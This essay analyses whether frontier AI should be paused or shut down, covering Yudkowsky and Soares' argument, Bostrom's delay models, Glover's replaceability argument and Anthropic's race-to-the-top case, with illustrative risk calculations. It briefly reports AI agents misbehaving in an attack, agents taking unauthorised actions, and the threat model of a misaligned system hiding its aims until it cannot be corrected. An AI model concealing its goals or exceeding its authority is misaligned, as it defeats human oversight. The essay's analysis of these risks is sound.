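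The GPT-4 point shows less than it seems to, because a model can know what people value without acting on it. Häggström replies to the complaint about clean-sounding stories that nobody denies the complications, and that if Amodei's years in the laboratory give him reason to expect them to work out in humanity's favour, he should explain why. thezvi similarly finds that the promise of very small risks is asserted without argument. Amodei has also objected that predictions of disaster tacitly assume that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one coherent goal. A reader commenting on *On the Adolescence of Technology* answers that people have argued carefully for this claim rather than assuming it.

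Amodei's scepticism about theory also counts against his own optimism. If nobody can predict the behaviour of advanced AI from first principles, that applies to predictions that it will be safe too. The book's claim that a superintelligence built today would be misaligned can reasonably be doubted, but the second premise is only that nobody yet knows how to make one reliably safe. Amodei comes close to conceding this when he asks for more time to work on alignment.

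### Whether failure would be final

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat any attempt to contain it, and that humanity would get no second try. They also expect no usable warning, because a system that people would correct if they saw its real aims has a reason to hide those aims until correction is impossible.

Bostrom thinks it "far from certain" that everyone would die even if someone deployed a misaligned superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues also cite a 2025 study from RAND, an American research organisation, on how hard it is to support a claim that human extinction is inevitable. But the third premise doesn't require extinction, because it would also be catastrophic and irreversible if people survived but permanently lost control of their future.

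The claim about warnings looks weaker than it did when the book came out. The agents in the Hugging Face attack misbehaved openly, and companies paused some of their work in response. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that those agents were too weak to hide anything or to win, and that systems strong enough to do both will give no warning. They may be right, but weaker systems would still have given early warnings, and the important question would be whether anyone acts on them.

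It is unclear what evidence could settle these questions in advance. Barrett and colleagues sort systems by how far anyone can check claims about them. Engineers can test a machine that exists. Licensing authorities routinely approve unbuilt designs, such as those for new reactors, because they can compare the designs with earlier ones. Superintelligence has no predecessors and no mature theory, so people can judge arguments that it will or won't be safe only by the quality of their reasoning.

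The book's argument needs all four of its claims to be true, so doubts about them accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. This is well short of "everyone dies", but it is about four times the 10% risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, so a reader can reject the book's title and still find its argument alarming.

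### From catastrophe to shutdown

Even if frontier AI were certain to cause a catastrophe, that alone would not establish what to do. Barrett and colleagues say the decision requires a broader claim, that each nation's system for developing frontier AI should be "decommissioned now", through an international treaty, to avoid a catastrophe. This depends on two claims beyond the book's main argument: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now. Barrett and colleagues judge that the book argues for these two claims "far less fully".

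One could therefore agree that superintelligence built with today's techniques would kill everyone and still oppose a shutdown. Some might hope for different techniques, such as the work of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on systems designed to make honest predictions without having goals of their own. Others might want developers to continue for another two years, learn from better models, and stop closer to the point of danger. Barrett and colleagues point out that the book's framing also omits what a nation could do alone and the catastrophes that people could cause with AI well short of superintelligence.

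The argument for acting now rests on forecasts. If AI begins to automate its own development, the last stage could take only months, and nobody would have advance warning of it. Scher and colleagues add that monitoring gets harder the longer governments wait, because specialised chips spread. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that America is serious about a deal. These are reasons to think that a late stop might come too late, but they don't establish that an early stop would do more good than harm.

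A rule about who has the burden of proof would decide whether to build frontier AI without anyone weighing the risks of building against the costs of stopping. Barrett and colleagues observe that the book can serve either as a case in its own right or as a challenge to someone else's claim that AI will be safe enough. If it is a challenge, the builder must answer it, much as a reactor's operator has to show that the reactor is safe. There is good reason to put the burden on the builder, who creates the risk. But nobody can currently prove that a superintelligence would be safe, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could answer all the serious objections to the book's case either, so whichever side has to prove its claim will lose.

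The two errors also have unequal consequences. According to the book, wrongly continuing to build leads to extinction, while nations that wrongly halt lose economic, medical and military benefits and may fall behind countries that refused to join. Barrett and colleagues treat both decisions as reversible, because a nation can leave a treaty or sign it later, but signing later is possible only if nobody has built a superintelligence in the meantime.

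### The price of waiting

A simple calculation makes the fourth premise more precise. Give a good outcome from building now a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of 0. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if developers build now, p′ the risk if they build after a pause, and x the share of the good outcome's value that the delay destroys. Building now is worth 1 − p on average. Waiting is worth (1 − p′)(1 − x). Waiting is therefore better if

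x < (p − p′) / (1 − p′).

If a pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, it is worthwhile unless the delay destroys more than about 11% of the value (0.10 / 0.90). All the figures here are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

| Risk if built now | Risk after a pause | Waiting wins if the delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 19% | 1% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
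| 95% | 50% | 90% |

A high risk is not enough to justify a pause. If a pause would reduce the risk only from 20% to 19%, it is worth hardly more than one that would reduce it from 2% to 1%. Scher and colleagues are right that no other industry accepts a 10% chance of killing everyone, but the case for a halt also depends on how a halt would change that chance.

A pause might also never end. Let q be the chance of that, and h the value of a world that permanently forgoes superintelligence. Waiting is then better if

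(1 − q)(1 − p′)(1 − x) + qh > 1 − p.

Suppose the risks are again 20% and 10%, and the delay reduces the value of the good outcome by 5%. If a permanent halt is worth nothing, waiting is better only if the chance of a permanent halt is below about 6%. If a permanent halt is worth half as much as the good outcome, that limit rises to about 15%. If it is worth more than 80% as much, waiting is better however likely the pause is to become permanent, because never having superintelligence would then be better than gambling on it now.

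This explains why the two sides react so differently to the possibility that a pause never ends. For someone who puts the risk at 95%, a permanent halt is better than building now if the halt is worth more than a twentieth as much as the good outcome. If someone shares Amodei's hopes for AI and puts the risk at a few per cent, even a small chance of losing those benefits for ever could outweigh everything a pause would gain.

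### The people who die while others wait

Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to extinction risk from AI, has made the most careful case that delay could do great harm. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He therefore rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, and likens it instead to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

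His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building then increases life expectancy if (1 − P) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where P is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone. This is true when P is below about 97%.

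That figure depends on treating each extra year of a very long life as worth as much as a year now, and on ignoring the option of waiting. Bostrom relaxes both assumptions in later models. In the first model that allows waiting, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a delay of about eight months for an initial risk of 20%, and a little over nine years for one of 50%. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because by then the deaths during another year of delay would outweigh the reduction in risk from another year of safety work.

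Very fast safety progress favours launching early because the work is soon done, and so does very slow progress, because waiting achieves little. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, as does reluctance to gamble with one's life. Giving extra weight to the worst-off usually shortens it, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

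A pause is easier to justify on Bostrom's figures than the 97% suggests. With 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5% of people die each year. On his assumptions, a pause that cut the risk from 20% to 10% would increase life expectancy if it lasted less than about five years.

The sum changes far more if it includes people who don't exist yet. Bostrom counts only those alive now, which Häggström finds odd in a philosopher known for emphasising future generations. In the new paper, Bostrom recalls showing in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced the risk of extinction. If the whole future counts, a few years' delay loses almost none of its value, so x is close to zero and only the chance of a permanent halt can count heavily against waiting.

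In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom admits that he set aside the analysis that puts reducing extinction risk first, and that finding the best date all things considered would require considering other factors. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to quote the paper's surgery comparison in favour of acceleration anyway.

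Even with better numbers, the comparison with surgery would be flawed, because a surgeon asks for the patient's consent first. An old man might reasonably accept a 20% risk of death for a chance of centuries of life, but that doesn't entitle him to accept it on behalf of his neighbour's children. Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

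Some defenders of the companies reply that the builders already have a strong reason to be careful, because a catastrophe would kill them too. Matthew Barnett makes this argument in the discussion below *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025). He thinks the laboratories and their critics disagree mainly about the size of the risks and benefits. But sharing a risk doesn't guarantee caution. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more.

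### Pauses that backfire or never end

The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell criticised the open letter of March 2023 for dwelling on hypothetical threats while ignoring existing misuse of AI. Other critics took the danger of extinction seriously but feared that a pause would make it worse or would never end.

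The usual example of how a pause could make things worse was an "overhang", in which chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops. When the pause ends, developers jump ahead instead of advancing in steps that others can learn from. This is a good objection to pausing only the largest training runs. Later proposals try to answer it by restricting more. Scher and colleagues would limit research on algorithms as well as training, and the ten-year plan's switch to inference-only chips would address part of the hardware problem.

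By 2026 Bostrom had listed more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. For example, an exemption for national security could move AI development from civilian companies to the military. People might also conclude that an early pause had been pointless and refuse a later one when it mattered. And if people ignored the warnings and no disaster followed, those who gave them would lose credibility.

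The fear that a pause would become permanent has some historical support. Germany took its oldest nuclear reactors offline for three months in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and by 2023 it had closed all its reactors. Biologists, however, paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed it. A pause on AI could easily follow the German pattern if developers had to prove that a system was safe before they could continue. It is hard to say what would count as proof when the main fear is that a system will hide its aims when people examine it. The 2025 Statement's condition of broad scientific consensus has the same problem.

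Bostrom describes how a pause could continue without anyone deciding to make it permanent. A government could keep postponing a launch date, just as a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water can put it off a minute at a time. Those in charge might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, by which time a new generation with the same preference would have replaced them.

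The more widely a pause applies, the more likely it is to become permanent. A leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions will stop waiting when a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban is effective because it leaves no competitor to catch up, but the lack of competition also makes the ban hard to end.

Defenders of a halt can accept some of this. Under most proposals people could keep using existing AI, and medical research would continue without superintelligence, so even a permanent halt would be worth far more than nothing. Bostrom himself says that a breakthrough against ageing from another source would make much longer waits worthwhile. Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last "potentially decades" and accept that it creates some risk of authoritarian control, but they think the present course creates more. OpenAI and Anthropic both resumed the work they suspended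 in 2026, which shows that stopping need not be permanent. This is weak evidence about a government ban, because a company can lift its own pause whenever it likes.

Advocates of a pause also disagree about when to ask for one. Sharpe argues that not building is a real option, but he thinks an immediate pause is neither feasible nor quite warranted yet, and wants countries to agree now on the warning signs that would trigger one. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied that it is unrealistic to wait for perfect timing. She would "slam the brakes" and worry about the benefits afterwards. Carl Shulman, who also took part in the discussion, thinks an early pause by America alone would do harm by narrowing its lead over its rivals.

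### What the extra time is for

Amodei objected to the 2023 letter by asking, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks studying alignment with models as weak as those of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" by comparison, and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

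The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what the co-founder would use the time for. Companies would run their operations more carefully, work on aligning models with human values, and test the models for longer. They would also develop interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Bostrom's models support the idea that some months are worth much more than others. Once developers have a system that could become a superintelligence, they can study that system and use it to help with safety research. He expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and slower gains after that. A pause of a few months at that stage could therefore achieve more than an equally long pause years earlier. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that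 developers should move quickly towards the capability, then slow down before deploying it fully.

This is a serious but not decisive argument against having stopped in 2023. Even without better models, people could have used the time to begin designing the safety protocols and outside audits that the letter called for, and Amodei himself now values time for public debate. The comparison with bacteria may also apply to experiments on the models of 2026, if a superintelligence differs from those models as much as they differ from GPT-4.

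A plan to pause late also depends on recognising the right moment and being able to stop then. Bostrom describes the leading developer's advantage as "a small number of months", which is roughly the length of the pause his models often recommend. If that lead has disappeared by then, the developer can't use it to pause.

Lifland thinks a year or two is too short. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even with AI helping with the research, and he doubts that anyone is close to knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence. If he is right, a short pause would leave p′ close to p and bring very little benefit, though a long one could be very valuable. If Amodei is right, most of the benefit would come in the first year or two.

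Neither of them can get that time from what Anthropic has done so far. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the company's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. They expect more from its 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research, which would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks if Anthropic repeated it throughout the period of rapid progress.

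## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A company can accept every reason for waiting and still build. Its leaders may say that other companies won't wait, and that the world will be safer with careful builders among the rest. This argument probably takes more people from the first question to the second than any other. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If we don't build frontier AI, others will.
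2. The outcome will be safer if we build it too.
3. So we may build it, and perhaps we ought to.

The premise that someone else will build frontier AI anyway supports only the claim that a developer may build it. If abstaining would change nothing, building does no extra harm, but it does no good either. The claim that a developer ought to build it depends on a second premise, that one more builder would make people safer, which needs its own evidence. News that a rival is ahead supports only the first premise.

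The argument also works only if a company may endanger people without their consent as long as it lowers the total danger. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, will accept this. People who think everyone has a right not to be put at risk may reject the conclusion even if both premises are true.

### Glover's weapons scientist

*It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) is the classic philosophical discussion of the first premise. Glover describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. The trouble is that the same excuse would cover working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since, as Glover points out, somebody can always be found to do those jobs too.

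Most people would reject the excuse in those cases, but it is hard to say why if only consequences matter. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on the essay, says Glover himself takes the consequentialist view that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference. He thinks such acts are much rarer than people suppose.

Glover doesn't think asking "what if everyone did that?" defeats the argument. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that the question must include every feature of the act that affects its results. The scientist should then ask what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally good candidate would otherwise take it, and the answer is again that nothing would change. Leaving out what other people will do can lead to disaster. For example, a country that disarms because it would be good if all countries did may end up the only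 one without weapons.

Glover's better answer is to consider the side effects of taking or refusing the job. If the scientist refuses, he could do useful research elsewhere, which the person who replaces him might not have done. If he says he is refusing on principle, he also makes the work a little less respectable among his colleagues, whereas the candidates who would have lost the job to him would only have complained about the shortage of posts. In Glover's words, "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Refusing also lets him campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly and hold the project back, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread beyond his work.

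These effects don't always outweigh the reasons for taking the job. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, whose refusal nobody would notice. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would draw attention, and a frontier AI company is much more like Russell. There are only a handful of these companies, and governments, investors and rivals watch what each one does.

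Glover uses the word "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Investment in AI may well behave like this. One more well-funded company persuades investors that the potential returns are real, which attracts more money and more companies. A company's departure could start a spiral in the other direction, though Glover warns that people can rarely tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go.

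An act can also do harm that is too thinly spread for anyone to notice. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a company that raised the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would hardly change any one person's chance of survival, but across eight billion people it would cause an expected eight million deaths.

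The essay also argues against the idea that one should refuse to do wrong oneself, whatever others do. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Bernard Williams had defended a similar idea using the case of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If he shoots one himself, the soldiers will free the other nineteen. Williams thought that the traveller's horror at killing was part of his moral outlook, and that he would lose his integrity if he treated it as just an unpleasant feeling. Glover replies that we can admire someone who can't bring himself to shoot and still think he chose wrongly. He adds that a man who refused in order to preserve his integrity, when shooting would have saved nineteen lives, would be thinking too much about himself.

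That reply is strong when the numbers are certain. The traveller knows that nineteen people will live and that the captive he shoots would have died anyway. An AI company only estimates that its presence will help, and it may add to the total danger instead of replacing danger that another developer would have caused.

The weapons laboratory also has only one vacancy, so if the scientist takes the job, nobody else can. But the number of AI companies isn't fixed, and when a new company builds frontier AI, the others usually keep building it too. Someone else may therefore build it whether or not the new company does. For the second premise to hold, the newcomer has to do more than take a place another company would have taken.

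### Professor Procrastinate

The argument so far has been about what other people will do, but companies sometimes say the same about themselves. They are going to build in any case, they say, so the only useful question is how. Philosophers have used the case of Professor Procrastinate to debate when someone may reason like this. Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) made the case famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job interview. The professor could do it, but if she agrees, she won't. If she agrees and does it, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and end up with a second-rate job. If she agrees and never does it, the student will get no job.

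Possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say she ought to decline, because things would actually go better if she declined than if she agreed.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to start building frontier AI. Suppose too that its best course is to enter, make AI safer, and stop if the danger grows too great, that the second best is to stay out, and that the worst is to enter and carry on when it should stop. If it entered, pressure from investors and rivals would lead it to carry on. A possibilist says that the company ought to enter and then stop if the danger grows too great, while an actualist says that it ought to stay out.

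So a promise to stop later does less to justify building than it seems to. Amodei's "we would stop" describes the best course, but an actualist asks whether Anthropic really would stop, and a sincere promise is only part of the evidence. Possibilists can justify entering more easily, but they would tell a company to enter even if it was certain to lose its nerve later and cause a catastrophe. They usually reply that the company has an unconditional duty to enter, but also a conditional duty to stay out if it won't stop.

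In other cases actualism is the more lenient view. Imagine a company about to start a dangerous training run. If it cancelled, its impatient managers would later start a larger and less secure one. The actualist tells the company to go ahead with the first run, because that is better than what would happen otherwise. On this view, the company's own recklessness gives it a reason to do a dangerous run that it could avoid. The possibilist tells it to cancel this run and not start the other one.

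Jackson and Pargetter's view implies that the first company ought to stay out, but also that it ought to enter and stop, because that option ranks above staying out. The company can't do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a problem for their theory, and Jackson and Pargetter themselves held that no ethical theory should make it impossible to do everything one ought. They could answer that the company has a duty to stay out only because it would fail to stop, so a company that would stop has no such duty.

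Neither actualism nor possibilism lets a company treat a decision it still has to make as already made. The actualist asks what would happen if the company trained the model and if it didn't, so not training has to be one of the options. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter, who distinguish evaluating options from selecting which ones to compare and say that the selection depends on the question being asked. Comparing training with and without safeguards therefore can't answer whether to train.

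Later conduct is a harder case. Holly Goldman, now Holly Smith, who devised the original case in 1978, came to think that someone is able to do a later act, in the sense that matters, only if wanting to do it now would lead them to do it then. By that test, the professor may treat her future laziness as fixed if no resolution she could make today would overcome it. A company can rarely say the same, because it can bind itself in ways she can't. It can give outsiders the power to halt a training run, or write a stopping rule into its contracts with investors. Until it has tried such measures, its claim that it would give in to the pressure mostly describes what it prefers.

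Outsiders are freer than the company to take its conduct as given. A friend who knows the professor well should advise her to decline, even if possibilists are right that she ought to agree. The philosopher Fred Feldman gives the example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. A regulator who expects a company to build frontier AI no matter what anyone says is in the same position as the professor's friend.

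### A forecast and a choice

The common phrase "AI is coming" combines a forecast about people the speaker doesn't control ("others will build it") with the speaker's own choice ("we will build it"). When a small start-up says it, it is close to a pure forecast. When a company that trains some of the world's most capable models says it, part of what is coming is that company's own work.

Leading AI companies that predict someone else will build it anyway are partly predicting each other's behavior. Each can point to the others as proof that abstaining is useless, and each may be right about what the others will do. But they could make the prediction false by all stopping together, which is why some of them talk of stopping if their rivals do.

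The forecast that someone else will build frontier AI anyway is incomplete without a date, even if it is correct. If one company withdrew and this delayed the same advances by only three weeks, its withdrawal would achieve little. A year's delay could achieve a lot, by Amodei's own account of the value of extra time. The useful question is therefore how much the company's participation speeds up AI's arrival and changes the condition in which it arrives.

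### Anthropic's version

Anthropic makes a version of this argument in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document it uses to train its models. Anthropic writes that AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in human history, and that it is developing AI anyway as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others. Commercial success is part of the bet, because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

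Later in the document, Anthropic says that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to whether AI systems matter morally. Anthropic says that competition, lack of time and immature science shape its efforts, but that it takes "full responsibility" for its actions. It also apologises to Claude for any unnecessary harm it may be causing, if Claude can be harmed.

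This is an unusually frank statement from a company about its own product. Anthropic concedes a good deal on the unconditional question by implying that the world as a whole is developing AI badly. It doesn't concede that it is wrong to take part, because the best course for a civilisation can differ from the best course for one company inside it. But Anthropic describes competition as part of its environment, when it is itself part of the competition that OpenAI and Google face.

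Amodei gives a different account of why taking part helps, which he calls the "Race to the Top" in his November essay. The idea is that a company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes its rivals to copy them. He denies that the term means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

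The second premise has two versions. In the constitution's version, careful developers take places at the frontier that careless ones would otherwise take. In the essay's version, careful developers make the others more careful, which could work even if a rival builds the most powerful system first. Amodei says in a footnote that this race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

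Amodei also names the strategy's main drawback. A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals who copy its safety practices also try to match its models, and they may copy the models much more faithfully, since customers pay for the models. If even the best current safety practices would not control a superintelligence, getting everyone to adopt them achieves little, while the acceleration does just as much harm. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record validates the strategy. Those sacrifices are evidence that the company means what it says, but they don't establish his claim that the total risk is lower than it would have been without Anthropic.

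### Counting the risk

The claim is easier to examine with numbers, though the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company stays out. If it enters, it has a 25% chance of being the first to build superintelligence, and if it is first, the risk is half as great. Its entry also speeds everyone up, which adds *a* percentage points to the risk whoever comes first. With the company in the race, the risk is

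0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 10 + *a* = 17.5 + *a*.

Entry therefore helps only if *a* is below 2.5 points. In general, the limit is the original risk, times the chance of being first, times the share of the risk the company would remove.

| Risk if it stays out | Chance of being first | Share of risk removed | Entry helps only if it adds less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | a half | 2.5 points |
| 20% | 25% | a tenth | 0.5 points |
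| 20% | 10% | a half | 1 point |
| 50% | 25% | a half | 6.25 points |
| 95% | 25% | a twentieth | 1.2 points |

A company that is much more careful than its rivals can still do harm by entering, because its care directly reduces the risk only if it gets there first, while the acceleration it causes adds to the risk whoever wins. Going faster can improve its chance of being first but is also likely to increase *a*.

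The race to the top raises the limit on *a*. Suppose the company's example lowers the risk from its rivals' systems by 2 points. A rival comes first 75% of the time, so the example lowers expected risk by 1.5 points, and entry now helps if *a* is below 4. On these figures, influencing rivals matters less than being first, but for a company with little chance of winning, it could be nearly the whole case for entry.

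The result also depends on whose place the entrant takes. Suppose the original 20% is the average of two companies with equal chances of being first, a careful one with a risk of 10% and a careless one with a risk of 30%. If a new company, also with a risk of 10%, takes its 25% chance equally from both, the limit is 2.5 points, as before. If it takes the whole 25% from the careless company, the limit doubles to 5 points. If it takes the whole 25% from the careful company, the limit is zero, because one careful company has replaced another. The third case is plausible. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Amodei says that many recruits have joined because of the company's responsible practices. Some of these people would otherwise have been the careful people at its rivals.

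Every company can make this calculation assuming it is the careful entrant, and most of them must be wrong, since they can't all be more careful than the rest. A company that slightly underestimates its own *a* and slightly overestimates its own care will conclude that it should enter, almost regardless of the facts.

The table's last row shows that the argument depends little on whether the risk is tolerable. Suppose everyone agreed that superintelligence had a 95% chance of killing us if the company stayed out, and the company could remove only a twentieth of that risk. The argument would still support building, as long as the company added less than about 1.2 points to the risk. If Amodei would keep his promise to stop even when his company was slightly safer than its rivals, he must have some reason other than replaceability, perhaps that some risks are wrong for anyone to impose, or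 that stopping would change what others do.

### What a shutdown might change

Some critics want a frontier company to test that last possibility by closing and announcing that it is doing so because powerful AI could end the human race and nobody knows how to make it safe. This would be Glover's principled refusal on a very large scale. Several companies have said that they might prefer to go slower but that others would carry on recklessly. The critics argue that if one of these companies actually stopped, governments would have to take the danger seriously and the other companies would learn that restraint was possible.

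The same sum applies to the proposal. Suppose *a* is 2 points, so that the company's presence reduces the risk from 20% to 19.5%, and closing would return it to 20%. If a public closure could lead governments to impose a pause that cut the risk to 10%, closing would be better as long as the chance of that was above 5%. If *a* were only half a point, the company would be doing more good by staying, and the chance would have to be above 20%. Nobody knows what the chance is, and even people who favour a shutdown doubt that it would bring about good regulation by itself.

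One objection to closing a careful AI company is that it could no longer do safety research. The company could instead stop training new models and spend all its money on safety research and on getting others to cooperate, for as long as the money lasts. It could still study its existing models and ask rivals for access to theirs. This would only partly answer the objection, because access to rivals' newest models would depend on their goodwill. The company's engineers might also leave for its competitors, which would make the risk higher than if the company had never existed.

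Outsiders might also misread the announcement. A company that loses money and then says it is closing for the good of humanity may look like a failed business making an excuse. A closure by OpenAI or Anthropic would be harder to dismiss, because investors value both so highly. Investors might sue, but that is a weak reason to keep doing something one believes could kill everyone.

Carl Shulman's objection to an early American pause also applies here if the companies that take over are in another country. In the discussion below Sharpe's essay, he argues that a closer international race leaves everyone less room for safety work, and that a government in such a race must be more convinced of the danger before it restrains its own companies. He compares a pause by America alone to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons and hoping for the best. A commenter called Larks suggests three ways he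 could be wrong. The other country might gain a large enough lead to have time to be careful. It might feel less hurried and pause as well. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thinks the first two are possible but less likely. He sees some truth in the third, but expects the gap to narrow anyway and most of the slowing to come early, when it is least useful.

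I­n the third case, the followers depend on the leader, and "others will build it anyway" is much less true than it sounds.

### Inevitability and restraint

A forecast that others will build AI can make that outcome more likely. Investors put money into a technology they think is coming, and officials don't spend effort on a treaty they think is hopeless. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argues in the same discussion that treating a moratorium as unrealistic makes it more so, since what is realistic depends partly on what the public says is realistic. Shulman answers that campaigners should ask for an agreement between states and avoid interim goals that would do great harm if the agreement never came.

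Elmore is right that predicting that something is inevitable can help bring it about, but a government that believed in a moratorium would still have to check that others were keeping to it. Such a prediction may also be true even if it is self-fulfilling. If every rival already believes it, a company that privately stops believing it doesn't change what those rivals will do.

History gives better grounds for doubting that every technology that can be built will be built. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that societies have often held back technologies they could have developed. Sharpe gives biological weapons, nuclear testing and human cloning as examples, and concludes that what people call "inevitable" is a choice rather than a law of physics. He accepts that the comparisons are imperfect, and that with AI, restraint is harder to verify and people have stronger reasons to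 abandon it.

The precedents for restraint differ from AI in important ways. Human cloning never promised profits on the scale of AI, and instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from far away. Even with a treaty, restraint can fail. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. The precedents show that restraint is possible, but not how likely it is with AI. Most also involve governments or whole professions acting together, so they bear more on whether the world could stop than on whether one company would achieve anything by stopping alone.

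### Evidence that entry makes AI safer

Nobody can observe the world in which Anthropic was never founded, so no single fact will settle the second premise. But there is evidence that bears on each term in the sum.

A good test of the race-to-the-top theory would use a dated list of safety practices, showing who adopted each one first, how soon others followed, and why. Testimony from rivals' managers would be stronger evidence than testimony from the company claiming credit. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, are a promising case. Anthropic committed to them first, OpenAI followed, and Amodei notes that a White House accord then recommended similar steps for the whole industry, which is the sequence the theory predicts. How much the evaluators reduce the risk depends on what they are allowed to see and whether anyone acts on what they find.

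Outsiders could look for evidence that one company would make a safer superintelligence than its rivals by running the same unannounced tests on every company's models and security, then publishing the results. Policies and statements of intent are poor substitutes for such tests. Anthropic's agents took unauthorised actions in 2026, so its reputation for care doesn't establish how much safer its superintelligence would be. Even good test results would describe today's models, and a company that is better at controlling those might not be better at controlling a superintelligence.

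Acceleration is the hardest term to measure, and companies have the least reason to publish data on it. Their internal records could show whether rivals brought forward a training run or raised spending in response to an Anthropic release. Anthropic's six-week delay is also a small test of whether rivals respond to its pace. If they slow down too, Anthropic's pace was probably driving theirs, which means that its presence adds more to the risk than it may want to believe and that its restraint achieves more. If they carry on at the same pace, the forecast that others will build anyway looks stronger. The result will be hard to interpret because six weeks is short and governments are putting pressure on the companies at the same time. The test would be more convincing if Anthropic said beforehand which results would persuade it that the world would be safer without Anthropic.

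## Stopping on condition that others stop

A company that expects its rivals to build frontier AI anyway can still offer to stop if they stop too. This is a middle position between holding that the company should keep building whatever its rivals do and holding that it should stop regardless.

As long as its rivals keep building, a company that sincerely offers to stop if they stop behaves exactly like one that refuses to stop, so a company can make the offer without changing anything it does. The offer means more if the company also says which rivals would have to stop and what evidence would convince it that they had.

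Two such offers don't guarantee a halt either. Suppose OpenAI would stop if and only if Anthropic did, and Anthropic would stop if and only if OpenAI did. Both companies would keep their word if both stopped, but also if both went on building, so someone would still have to arrange for them to stop together.

### Who has taken the position

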